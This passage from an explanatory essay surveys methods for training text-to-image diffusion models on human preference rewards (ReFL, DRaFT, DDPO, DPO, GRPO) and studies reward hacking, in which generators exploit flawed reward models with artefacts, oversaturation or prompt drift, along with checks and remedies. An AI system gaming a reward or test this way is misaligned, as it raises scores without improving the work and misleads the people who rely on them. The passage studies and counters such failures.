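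*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version called ReFL. The paper's reward model gave uniformly low scores during the first 15 of 40 denoising steps, but after 30 steps its scores generally separated good pictures from bad ones. ReFL therefore stops at a random point in the last ten steps, has the network predict the finished picture, scores that prediction, and passes the gradient back through the single step that produced it. People preferred the trained generator to the original Stable Diffusion in 58.8% of comparisons on 466 prompts from real users, and in 58.5% on 90 deliberately difficult prompts.

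In the same test, a generator trained by Lee and colleagues' method won only 39.5% of comparisons with the original. Xu and colleagues suggest that real users' prompts are harder than the simple ones that method was designed for, and that weights between 0 and 1 never quite remove the influence of bad pictures. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison deserves some caution because Xu and colleagues ran Lee's method themselves. They also describe the rating procedure as consistent with an earlier one in which they had ranked the pictures, so the raters may not have been outsiders.

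In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) passed the gradient back through all 50 steps, a method they call DRaFT. It worked, but the gradient could grow out of control as it passed back through them. Passing it through the last step alone gave the most reward for the computing time, though Xu and colleagues had found using only the last step very unstable. Unlike Xu and colleagues, Clark and colleagues adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged, which may explain some of the disagreement.

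Multiplying the added weights by a number between 0 and 1 produces a generator between the original and the fully trained one. A tester could therefore train once, generate cat images at several settings, and ask taskers which setting produced the best pictures.

DRaFT raised the LAION predictor's attractiveness score more than 200 times faster than a competing reinforcement learning method. The pictures improved at first, but the generator eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring picture every time. Methods like DRaFT have to rely on a reward model because taskers can't supply a gradient. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) warns that this is risky when the reward model is imperfect.

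### Rewarding the steps that led to a good picture

Reinforcement learning needs only the score. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, call their method denoising diffusion policy optimisation, or DDPO. It is a policy-gradient method, which means that it makes the actions that led to a high reward more probable. It estimates the direction in which to change the weights as

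average over generated pictures of *r*(*x*₀) · Σₜ ∇ ln *p*(*x*ₜ₋₁ | *x*ₜ, prompt)

The sum runs over the denoising steps, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Suppose that at some step the network's mean for one pixel was 0.50 and the noise moved it to 0.53. The update moves the mean up towards 0.53 if the finished picture scores above the average for its prompt, and down if it scores below. For most pixels in most pictures, the noise had nothing to do with the score, so a single picture is a poor guide. The useful part of the update appears only when averaged over many pictures, and Black and colleagues generated 256 new ones for every round of updates.

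The score can come from any source, and one that Black and colleagues used was the size of the compressed image file. They also used the LAION predictor on a list of 45 common animals, including cats. After 20,000 scored pictures, the average score for wolves had risen from 5.95 to 6.63, and the generator had shifted from natural-looking animals to artistic drawings. The effect carried over to animals and household objects that weren't on the list. The LAION predictor had learned from ratings in which most of the top pictures were artworks, so in a cat test the same training would favor artistic pictures, not necessarily more cat-like ones. Black and colleagues don't report any human evaluation.

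Taskers could provide the scores for DDPO. According to Clark and colleagues, DDPO reached an average LAION score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored pictures. At three seconds a rating and $10 an hour, rating each of those pictures once would cost about $420, and rating each twenty times would cost about $8,300. Training would have to pause for the taskers about 195 times, but it would be affected only by their mistakes and not by a reward model's. Single ratings are noisy, as the earlier arithmetic on top-rated images showed, but training doesn't depend on ranking any one picture correctly, and independent errors largely cancel over thousands of pictures.

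Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) published a similar method in *DPOK* at about the same time. Their clearest example is the prompt "Four roses", which is also a brand of whiskey. Stable Diffusion tended to draw whiskey. ImageReward, the reward model, gave such pictures low scores, and after training the generator drew flowers. They also trained separate generators on four prompts, one of which was "A cat and a dog", and compared them with generators trained by imitation, as in Lee and colleagues. Each method supplied 160 pictures, and eight raters judged each comparison between sets of four. On average, the raters preferred the reinforcement learning pictures, both for matching the prompt and for quality. Four prompts are few, and training a generator on one prompt is easier than training it on everything people might type, but a search for a cat-like image needs only one prompt.

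### The cost of leaving the original generator

Fan and colleagues worried that a generator trained only on reward would lose skills that it had learned from real images. They added a KL penalty, a cost for moving the trained generator's distribution away from the original. Write *p*₀ for the original distribution over pictures and *p* for the new one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is

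KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀) = Σ *p*(*x*) ln [*p*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)]

with the sum over all possible pictures. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and otherwise positive. It grows large when the new generator often makes pictures that the original almost never made. The training objective becomes

(average of *r*(*x*) over pictures drawn from *p*) − β · KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀)

β sets the price of departing from the original.

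The divergence between finished pictures is as hard to calculate as their probabilities. Fan and colleagues proved that it can't exceed the sum of the average divergences at the separate denoising steps, so they penalised that sum instead. Each term is easy to calculate, because the divergence between two bell curves with the same spread is the squared distance between their means, divided by 2σ². In an experiment with pictures of a green rabbit, the generator trained without the penalty tended to produce garish colours and unnatural shapes.

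The objective has an exact solution, which shows where training is heading whatever method gets it there. Define a new distribution

*p*\*(*x*) = *p*₀(*x*) · e^(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of *p*₀(*x*) · e^(*r*(*x*)/β) over all pictures and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*r*(*x*) = β ln [*p*\*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)] + β ln *Z*

Put this expression in place of *r*(*x*) in the objective, and the terms with *p*₀ cancel. What remains is

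β ln *Z* − β · KL(*p* ‖ *p*\*)

*Z* doesn't depend on *p*, and the divergence is zero when *p* equals *p*\* and positive otherwise. The best possible generator is therefore *p*\*, which multiplies the original probability of each picture by an exponential of its reward.

### Three kinds of cat

Suppose the original generator, asked for a cat, produces only three kinds of picture. Ordinary cats make up 90% of its output and have a reward of 1. Vivid cats, which people somewhat prefer, make up 9.9% and have a reward of 2. The remaining 0.1% are artefacts, such as cats with an extra face, and the reward model mistakenly gives them a reward of 8. At β = 1 the weights are 0.90 × e¹ = 2.45 for ordinary cats, 0.099 × e² = 0.73 for vivid cats and 0.001 × e⁸ = 2.98 for artefacts. They add up to 6.16, so artefacts make up 2.98/6.16, or 48%, of the new output.

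| | Ordinary cats | Vivid cats | Artefacts | Average reward | KL from original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original generator | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.11 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 82.1% | 14.9% | 3.0% | 1.36 | 0.09 |
| β = 1 | 39.7% | 11.9% | 48.4% | 4.51 | 2.69 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.07% | 0.06% | 99.9% | 7.99 | 6.89 |

With a very large β, the generator samples from its original distribution and ignores the reward. As β shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the kind of picture with the highest score. At β = 0.5 the generator still samples at random, but almost every sample is the kind of picture a maximising search would return. The average reward rises all the way down the table, so an engineer who watched only the reward would think training was steadily improving.

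The change is sudden because artefacts become as common as ordinary cats when e^(7/β) makes up for their being 900 times rarer, which happens at β = 7/ln 900, or about 1.03. If artefacts were a thousand times rarer still, at one picture in a million, the crossing point would only fall to about 0.51, because it is proportional to the difference in reward but depends only on the logarithm of rarity. A good original generator therefore gives some protection against bizarre pictures, which a search over raw pixels doesn't have, but a big enough scoring mistake overcomes it.

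If the reward model scored the artefacts correctly, say at 0, hard training would do no such damage. Vivid cats would make up about 45% of the output at β = 0.5 and 86% at β = 0.25. The right value of β therefore depends on how large the reward model's worst mistakes are, which nobody knows in advance.

Choosing the picture with the highest reward from 31 samples of the original generator produces an artefact about 3% of the time, just as at β = 2, but it produces a vivid cat 93% of the time, compared with 15% at β = 2. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so an artefact with a reward of 8 gets no more benefit than one with 2.1. The exponential uses their size, so one huge mistake outweighs many small improvements. This difference may be one reason why Lee and colleagues' simple selection held up so well against training. Selection is still unsafe with many samples, since the best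 of 6,600 would be an artefact 99.9% of the time.

The formula describes the end point of training, but a real run may stop well short of it, so in practice the number of training steps can matter as much as β. DDPO can reward an artefact only after the generator has produced one. With 256 pictures a round and artefacts at one in a thousand, the chance of at least one in a round is about 23%, so the first would probably appear within a few rounds. Its reward would be far above average, and the update would make similar pictures more likely in the next round. Black and colleagues used no KL penalty and instead picked the last saved version before the pictures began to deteriorate. They cite evidence from earlier work that a penalty may do little more than this kind of early stopping.

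### Learning from the chosen pairs directly

The rearranged formula for *r*(*x*) has another use. It says that the reward of a picture is, apart from a constant, β times the log of how much more probable the best generator makes it. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference the unknown constant β ln *Z* disappears. If taskers chose picture *w* over picture *l* for the same prompt, a generator can train on the choice itself:

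loss = −ln σ( β ln [*p*(*w*) / *p*₀(*w*)] − β ln [*p*(*l*) / *p*₀(*l*)] )

This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) traces it to Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, and its extension to image generators, Diffusion-DPO, to Wallace and colleagues in 2024. As in imitation, Diffusion-DPO replaces the unknown probabilities with denoising errors. It compares how well the trained and original generators remove noise from the chosen picture and from the rejected one.

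Suppose β = 1 and training has made the chosen picture twice as probable as before and the rejected one half as probable. The difference between the log ratios is ln 2 − ln ½ = ln 4, which implies a 4/5, or 80%, chance that a tasker picks the chosen picture. If only 75% of taskers pick it, the difference is slightly too large, and training on the dissenting choices reduces it.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* lists the problems with reinforcement learning that DPO avoids. Reinforcement learning needs new pictures from the current generator for every update, tends to be unstable, and requires engineers to train and run several large models. DPO needs the rated pairs of pictures, the original generator and the new generator. It also has no separate reward model whose mistakes the training could exploit. But the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two pictures change relative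 to each other, so it can fall even if both become less probable. The lost probability then goes to other pictures, which taskers may never have seen.

With DPO, a low β can also make the generator follow a majority preference almost every time. Suppose three-quarters of taskers prefer a vivid cat to an ordinary one, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln 3. The best generator multiplies the odds of vivid against ordinary cats by 3^(1/β). At β = 1 the odds triple. At β = 0.1 they rise by a factor of 59,049, and the original 9.9% share of vivid cats becomes practically 100%. The quarter of taskers who prefer ordinary cats would hardly ever see one, even if every tasker had answered carefully.

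Human comparisons between variants of this method tend to be small. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) describes a blind study that compared the paper's variant with Diffusion-DPO and other methods on 100 prompts. The study used 500 pairs, about 100 for each competing method, and two or three people judged each pair, for 1,500 judgments in all. A win rate from 100 pairs has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so a study of this size could fail to detect an advantage as large as ReFL's 58.8%.

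### Comparing pictures within a group

Many of the latest methods go back to reinforcement learning and change how they judge success. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, came from work on language models. The generator makes a group of pictures from one prompt, and each picture's reward becomes an advantage, its standing within the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

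The update makes the generator more likely to repeat the steps that led to above-average pictures and less likely to repeat those that led to below-average ones. It clips large changes so one round can't move the generator very far, and the objective usually includes the KL penalty.

Flow models posed an additional difficulty because their steps involve no randomness, which leaves no alternative actions to compare. A flow network predicts a direction in which to move the whole picture, and once the starting noise is drawn, every later step is fixed. Two methods from 2025, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, add fresh noise at every step and correct the direction to compensate, so that in theory the finished pictures have the same distribution as before. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports that DanceGRPO trained on CLIP and a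 later version of HPSv2. Flow-GRPO combined PickScore with an automatic check on whether the picture contained the right objects in the right arrangement.

Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the updates at a steady size, but it can also magnify noise. In an example from *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four pictures with CLIP scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four pictures with scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369 get the same advantages, though the differences are a tenth as large and may be meaningless. The prompt "a cat" is likely to produce groups like the second. If all four pictures show a good cat, training still changes the model as strongly as if one of them had not shown a cat.

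Sun and colleagues' remedy is to leave out the division within the group and raise each picture's distance from the group average to a power greater than one, keeping its sign. If the power is 2, the top picture in the widely spread group gets 100 times the advantage of the top picture in the narrow group. A division over the whole batch of prompts then keeps the updates at a manageable size. They compared this method with DanceGRPO on GenEval, an automatic test of whether pictures contain what the prompt asked for. The score rose from 0.51 to 0.53 for an old version of Stable Diffusion, and from 0.54 to 0.67 for FLUX.1 Dev, a generator more than ten times the size. GenEval doesn't use human ratings, so these gains don't show that people prefer the pictures. Because it tests for the right objects, it would also hardly distinguish one good cat picture from another.

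Pref-GRPO, another successor, handles small differences by comparing the pictures in a group two at a time and rewarding each picture for how often it wins. This brings the training closer to what taskers do well. A group of eight pictures makes 28 pairs, which one tasker could judge in under 90 seconds.

### What outsiders can know about commercial generators

Researchers ran most of these experiments on generators whose weights anyone can download, so others can repeat the training, compare the new generator with the original, and see which images the reward model scores highly. For a commercial product, an outsider would need to know which ratings the company collected, what it asked the raters, which training method it used, and when it stopped training.

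Ban and colleagues publicly describe the votes, the scoring rules and the amount of training behind what they call a frontier generator. Other evidence is only suggestive. HPSv3 was trained partly on Midjourney users' choices, but that doesn't show whether Midjourney trains its own generators on them. A high rank on a public arena doesn't prove that a generator was trained on votes either, because better training images could also raise its rank.

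ChatGPT's picture of a plain cat is modest evidence that heavy training against human ratings can leave the concept of a cat intact, but only if the developers trained the image generator that way.

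## Checking whether a higher score still means a better image

Training can raise a generator's average reward while its pictures get worse, as in the example with three kinds of cat. If the artefacts in that example have a true reward of 0, the true average rose only from 1.10 to 1.12 as β fell to 2, then dropped to 0.63 at β = 1.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy score without improving the target, or while harming it. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a reward is hackable if some generator that maximises it makes worse pictures on average than the original generator. A generator's pictures can therefore become much worse than its best ones without meeting the strict definition, as long as they are still better on average than the original generator's.

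### Three measurements at each checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the generator from some stage of training. To find the point where the reward stops being a good guide, a tester can do the following:

1. Keep the original generator, and set aside some prompts that training won't use. For a cat search, new random noise for the prompt "a cat" will do.
2. Save a checkpoint every 50 steps or so, and have each one make pictures from the prompts set aside.
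3. Score these pictures with the reward used in training.
4. Score them again with reward models that training didn't use.
5. Show new taskers each picture beside one from the original generator, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which looks more like a cat.
6. Plot all three results against the number of training steps. Go back to the last checkpoint before the taskers' choices started to get worse while the training reward kept rising.

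Human comparisons cost little at this scale. Judging 300 pairs for each of 18 checkpoints, with one tasker per pair and ten seconds per choice, would take 15 hours, or $150 at $10 an hour. Each win rate would have a margin of error of just under six percentage points, so a fall from 65% to 55% would probably be detectable, but a fall from 60% to 57% would not.

A rare artefact can easily be absent from 300 random pictures. The tester should therefore also generate about 3,000 pictures at each checkpoint and show taskers the 20 with the highest rewards, because pictures that the reward model badly overrates will be near the top of its ranking.

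The outside reward models in step 4 can give an early warning. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) plots the training reward against an outside reward. If the outside reward falls or barely rises as the training reward climbs, the generator is probably exploiting the reward it trains on. For example, in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP's score alone and tracked the scores from three other models. ICT mainly measures how well the picture fits the prompt, while HPS and HP predict which pictures people prefer.

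| Change from the original generator | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP (used in training) | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

The scores diverge between steps 200 and 300, but the table doesn't show why. The later pictures might be garbled, or they might fit the prompt better but be less attractive, which wouldn't be a failure in a test of how cat-like they are. Taskers would have to look at the pictures to find out which.

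Averages can also hide failures in individual pictures. When Ba and colleagues trained a generator on HPS alone, 88% of its pictures beat the original generator's on HPS, but only 8% beat them on all four scores. About 6% would have done so if each score had been an independent coin flip.

An outside reward model is a less useful check if it was trained on the same ratings as the training reward. HPSv3's training data, for instance, include samples of the human choices used to train PickScore and ImageReward, so a high score from either model is weaker evidence that a generator trained with HPSv3 has improved.

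### Training Janus-Pro on different rewards

The most detailed study of reward hacking in image generators is by Hong and colleagues, who published it in January 2026. They trained Janus-Pro, a generator that builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. Each training run was to last about 3,000 steps, and the runs differed in their reward:

- HPSv2, which predicts human preference
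- Grounding DINO, which detects whether the requested objects are present
- ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together

Hong and colleagues tracked eight scores during training. Each reward mostly improved its own score and closely related ones. When HPSv2 was the reward, the preference and attractiveness scores rose while the scores for objects and meaning fell. The reverse happened when the reward was Grounding DINO or ORM. PickScore and two broader measures did not rise steadily in any run. The paper plots only the first 1,200 steps of the HPSv2 run because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

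The pictures changed in ways that fit the rewards. Training on HPSv2 produced oversaturated colours, and adding Grounding DINO didn't fix this. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes with the object in the middle, which presumably makes the object easy to detect. Artefacts appeared under all four rewards, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To find out why training didn't remove the artefacts, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures. Each pair came from a single prompt and had one picture that people had judged free of artefacts and one they had judged flawed. A good reward should score the clean picture higher. In the table, ArtifactReward is the researchers' own detector, and ties count as half right in the accuracy figures.

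| Reward | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Coin flips would score between 0.43 and 0.57 about 95% of the time, so HPSv2 did no better than chance. The LAION predictor did slightly worse than chance, which suggests that it tends to favour the flawed pictures. Grounding DINO was right in 46 of the 59 pairs where its scores differed, but it usually gave both pictures the same score. An object detector can score a cat with two tails as highly as a normal cat because both pictures contain a cat. These ties don't steer training towards the clean picture.

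### Why the realism score still rose

A result from WISE, a test that includes a realism score, seems to contradict all this. The original small version of Janus-Pro scored 0.355, and the version trained on HPSv2 scored 0.452. GPT-4o gave these scores, so they don't show that people found the pictures more realistic, but the gain is large enough to need an explanation.

The small generator's pictures were poor to begin with, so better light and sharper textures could make them more realistic overall and raise the average rating, even if artefacts such as wrong limbs remained. ArtifactReward's own score didn't rise meaningfully in any of the four runs, which fits this explanation. The result could also depend on which checkpoint was rated with WISE, which Hong and colleagues don't state. A copy saved before the collapse would score better than one saved after it.

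They also repeated the training on a version of Janus-Pro with about seven times as many weights. This time HPSv2 lowered the realism score. Two other tests, both also scored by AI models, gave a similar picture:

| Test | Generator | Original | Trained on HPSv2 | Trained on HPSv2 and ArtifactReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WISE, realism | Small | 0.355 | 0.452 | 0.576 |
| WISE, realism | Large | 0.547 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
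| LMM4LMM, perception | Small | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.446 |
| LMM4LMM, perception | Large | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.445 |
| EvalAlign, faithfulness | Small | 0.764 | 0.757 | 0.930 |
| EvalAlign, faithfulness | Large | 0.869 | 0.854 | 1.068 |

Training on HPSv2 raised two of the three scores for the small generator and lowered all three for the large one, though some of the changes are tiny. A plausible reason is that HPSv2 distinguishes bad pictures from decent ones but ranks decent ones poorly. The large generator started with a higher realism score than the small one reached after training, so it had less room to improve and could more easily get worse. A reward that improved one generator may therefore harm a newer one, so the tester has to repeat the check for each new generator.

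### The same problem with newer reward models

HPSv2 dates from 2023, so a better reward model might fix the problem. Yang and colleagues tested two newer ones, HPSv3 and their own DiT-Reward, by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to score well on each. Every 60 training steps, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rated the images it produced for 2,048 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10.

The DiT-Reward score rose from −0.94 to 5.06 and was still rising after both AI judges' ratings had peaked. By about step 1,020, reward hacking was visible in both runs. Faces and objects had become rigid and front-facing, invented details had accumulated, and the pictures followed their prompts less closely. HPSv3 tended to increase saturation and contrast, while DiT-Reward could produce muted colours and unrequested faces. Both reward models were trained on the same mixture of human choices, so their different faults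 probably come from their underlying networks.

DiT-Reward was still the better reward. Over 18 checkpoints, GPT-5's average rating was 7.41 for the generator trained on DiT-Reward, 7.18 for the one trained on HPSv3, and 7.29 for the original generator. By GPT-5's ratings, training on HPSv3 made the pictures slightly worse on average. Gemini rated both trained generators above the original, with 7.02 for DiT-Reward, 6.61 for HPSv3, and 6.53 for the original. Yang and colleagues didn't have people compare the checkpoints, so it isn't known exactly when people would have started to find the pictures worse.

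Kao and colleagues give a clear example of what HPSv3 can miss. The prompt asked for a cone-shaped chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the generator added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. A generator trained on Kao and colleagues' written criteria kept to the hat and the snowball. They measured how well the generators followed instructions on two tests, each with short and long prompts:

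| Test | Original | Trained on HPSv3 | Trained on written criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIIF, short prompts | 65.3 | 68.8 | 71.6 |
| TIIF, long prompts | 62.7 | 64.3 | 67.9 |
| UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.0 | 58.8 | 62.7 |
| UniGenBench++, long prompts | 64.0 | 62.6 | 66.9 |

HPSv3 improved the generator on TIIF but made it worse on the other test, so a developer who had run only TIIF would have missed the decline.

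The training method can add its own faults. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that generators trained with ReFL or DRaFT often make over-detailed pictures full of fine noise. Both methods use the reward model's gradient, which can push the generator towards small patterns that raise the score.

### A stronger KL penalty

*PAST* (2026), a paper on faster image generation, still describes reward hacking as unresolved. The oldest remedy is the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the original generator.

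A moderate penalty can leave most of the score gain intact. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) lists results for a generator trained on PickScore with Flow-GRPO. PickScore rose from 22.34 to 23.41 without the penalty and to 23.31 with it, so the penalty reduced the gain by about a tenth. ImageReward, which wasn't part of the training, rose from 0.87 to 1.24 without the penalty and to 1.28 with it. These are all machine scores, and the difference on ImageReward is small.

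But the penalty doesn't reliably prevent hacking. Yang and colleagues and Kao and colleagues both used a penalty with β = 0.01 and still saw hacking. The effect of β depends on the reward's scale, so a tester can't assume that a value that worked for one reward will work for another.

A stronger penalty also blocks good changes. If two pictures have the same reward, the best generator under the penalty is still more likely to make the one that the original made more often. He and colleagues object that this keeps a generator close to a model that wasn't very good in the first place. In a cat test, the most cat-like picture might be a caricature that the original generator almost never drew, and a strong penalty would keep it rare.

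He and colleagues therefore penalise only suspicious pictures. They rank each batch by the training reward and by two other reward models, the LAION predictor and ImageReward. A picture that beats 95% of its batch on the training reward but only 40% and 30% on the other two gets a suspicion score of 0.60, which is 0.95 minus the average of 0.40 and 0.30. They report that penalising roughly the 10% of pictures with the highest suspicion scores was enough to prevent hacking. But the method can only catch mistakes that the other two models don't share. The LAION predictor scored the flawed picture higher in 118 of Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs, so it could make an artefact look less suspicious.

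They also periodically replace the original generator with a recent copy and measure the penalty from that copy. This lets training go further, but the penalty no longer counts drift from before the replacement. A fault that grows slowly could therefore build up over several replacements.

### Stopping early

Early stopping requires only the checks needed to choose the stopping point. It would have avoided the collapse in Hong and colleagues' HPSv2 run and the rigid faces in Yang and colleagues' runs. It may also do much of what a KL penalty does. In experiments on language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores were treated as the truth. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the original model, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. If image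 generators behave the same way, a tester who stops at the right distance doesn't need the penalty.

Ba and colleagues object that stopping early doesn't remove the cause of the problem. They made 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest reachable reward differs between prompts, so a single stopping point will be too late for some and too early for others. They blame training towards one fixed maximum for every prompt. That seems slightly off, because the maximum is a constant in the loss and doesn't affect the gradient. The problem is that the loss keeps pushing for a higher reward after a prompt has reached its limit. This objection matters little in a search that uses only the prompt "a cat".

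Their alternative gives each prompt its own goal. They generate 50 pictures for the prompt and keep those that no other picture matches or beats on every reward. Training then moves the weaker pictures' scores towards those of the pictures kept. Ten annotators preferred the new method's picture 76% of the time against the original generator's and 74% of the time against one from a generator trained on HPS, even though Ba and colleagues used each competitor's best checkpoint. That suggests early stopping can miss a good deal of improvement. All the published win rates are exact multiples of 1/93, so each may rest on as few as 93 judgments, which would give a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

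### Several rewards together

A picture that exploits one reward model may score badly on another. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that combining reward models reduces this problem in language models.

Using HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together as rewards raised the large Janus-Pro image generator's WISE realism score from 0.547 to 0.570, much higher than with either reward alone. But the colours stayed too bright and the artefacts remained. Neither the individual rewards nor their sum reliably penalises a duplicated limb.

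Adding a weak reward model can also make a good one less effective. Ba and colleagues trained on four reward models at once, with several sets of weights. In the best of these runs, 13.4% of the pictures beat the original generator's on all four scores. Training on just one of them, HP, did as well, at 13.7%. They found that HP predicts people's choices 88% of the time and CLIP 60%, so including CLIP may have added more errors than information.

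If the objective combines all the available reward models, none of them can serve as the outside measurement in step 4, so at least one should stay out of training.

### Artefact detectors

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward using about 200 generated pictures, each labelled for whether it contained artefacts. They asked a general vision-language model whether a picture contained unrealistic artefacts, had a language model rewrite the question based on the first model's mistakes, and kept the versions that worked best. The reward is the probability that the vision-language model answers "no" when the only possible answers are "yes" and "no".

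Adding this reward to HPSv2 raised all six scores in the earlier table, and WISE realism rose most. The WISE score for attractiveness fell from 0.612 to 0.547 for the small generator, probably because the colours became less vivid. A tester who cares more about a realistic cat than vivid colours would accept that. But AI models supplied all of these scores. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the 200 or so pictures used to build the detector, so the detector's accuracy of 0.80 may be somewhat overstated.

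The detector also has a loophole that matters for cats. One published version of the improved question tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles and intentional surreal elements, so a neatly painted cat with three faces could pass as surrealism. Because the detector is part of the objective, once the search produces images that exploit such a loophole, training will push towards more of them.

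Ba and colleagues use GPT-4o as a detector and keep it out of the objective. At fixed intervals, it checks for the early signs of collapse typical of each reward model. If it finds any, the system removes the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples. The generator is never rewarded for passing the check, so it has much less opportunity to learn to fool it.

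### Written criteria

Kao and colleagues found that written criteria did better on the two instruction tests. They also had 30 graduate students pick the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts. The pictures came from the original generator, one trained on an ordinary reward model, one trained on criteria from an older method, and one trained on the new criteria. The last generator's pictures won 44.8% of the 600 votes, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

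The published margin of error of about four points is correct only if the votes were independent, but all 30 students judged the same 20 sets of pictures. If the new method's share of the vote typically varied by 25 points from prompt to prompt, the margin of error would be about 11 points, and the result would still be well above chance.

Explicit criteria can also be wrong, but anyone can read them and notice the problem. One heavily weighted criterion in the published list puts composition and atmosphere above literal accuracy, including the number of objects, when the picture is much more attractive. Under that criterion, a cat image with an extra face could still score well. A tester can delete the criterion before training, but the same preference inside HPSv3 would be very hard to find.

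### New ratings on the latest pictures

Retraining the reward model at intervals can correct its mistakes, while other remedies try to work around them. The retraining uses new ratings of the generator's latest pictures, including the highest-scoring ones. If the generator has begun to add extra faces, they will appear in the new pairs, and taskers who look carefully will reject them.

In a run of 150 rounds, stopping every ten rounds to collect 500 comparisons at ten seconds each would take about 21 hours of tasker time, at a modest cost of about $210. The delay may be a greater burden than the cost.

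Published evidence for this remedy in image generators is thin. ArtifactReward is the most encouraging example, since about 200 labels on the right kind of picture produced a better artefact detector than HPSv2's 798,000 choices. But Hong and colleagues collected those labels only once, and didn't test whether repeated rounds of rating keep up with a generator that is still changing. The old experiments on fooling images give a reason for doubt, because retraining a digit classifier for fifteen rounds on the images that had fooled it made no difference. The remedy should work better here, because a generator of realistic pictures can produce fewer strange images than a search over raw pixels, but the tester still has to repeat the human check after every update.

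### Finding which part failed

To decide whether to trust a picture's very high score, the tester can check the reward model's prediction against people's choices. If the model scores the picture 3 points above an ordinary tabby, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that 95% of people should choose the picture over the tabby. The tester can show the pair to 100 new taskers and ask them the same question the original raters answered.

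If only 40 of them choose the high-scoring picture, the reward model has failed. If 85 do, it has ranked the two pictures correctly but overestimated the high-scoring one. Some overestimation is normal when a picture is chosen for its high score.

The new taskers might also differ from the original raters in taste or attention. To rule this out, the tester can mix in some pairs from the reward model's training data. If the new taskers agree with the old choices about as often as the original raters agreed with each other, their rejection of the high-scoring picture means the reward model scored it too high.

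Most reward models learned which picture people prefer, so the tester should also ask directly whether the picture looks like a cat. The answers to the two questions point to different faults:

| Answer to the original question | "Does this look like a cat?" | Where the fault lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taskers reject the picture | Yes or no | The reward model, which predicted their choices wrongly |
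| Taskers choose the picture | No | The original question, which asked about something other than cat-likeness |
| Taskers choose the picture | Yes | Any remaining fault is in the wording of the cat question or in human judgment |

In the last case, a better reward model won't help. If the picture has a fifth leg that most people overlook, a model that predicts their answers perfectly will give it a high score, and new ratings of the same kind will confirm that score.

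## Finding what the taskers themselves miss

Even if a reward model predicts every answer of honest and attentive taskers, including the mistaken ones, the image it scores highest could still disappoint. Changes too small to notice can shift people's choices, and people may rate an exaggerated cat above a normal one. Averaging their answers discards disagreement, and some facts about a picture aren't visible in it.

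### Changes too small to notice

When people see two slightly altered copies of the same photograph of an omelette and are asked which is more cat-like, their answers aren't quite random. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the Google DeepMind experiments that found this. The researchers used six neural networks to compute adversarial perturbations that raised or lowered the networks' score for a label such as "cat". They limited the change in any colour value to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

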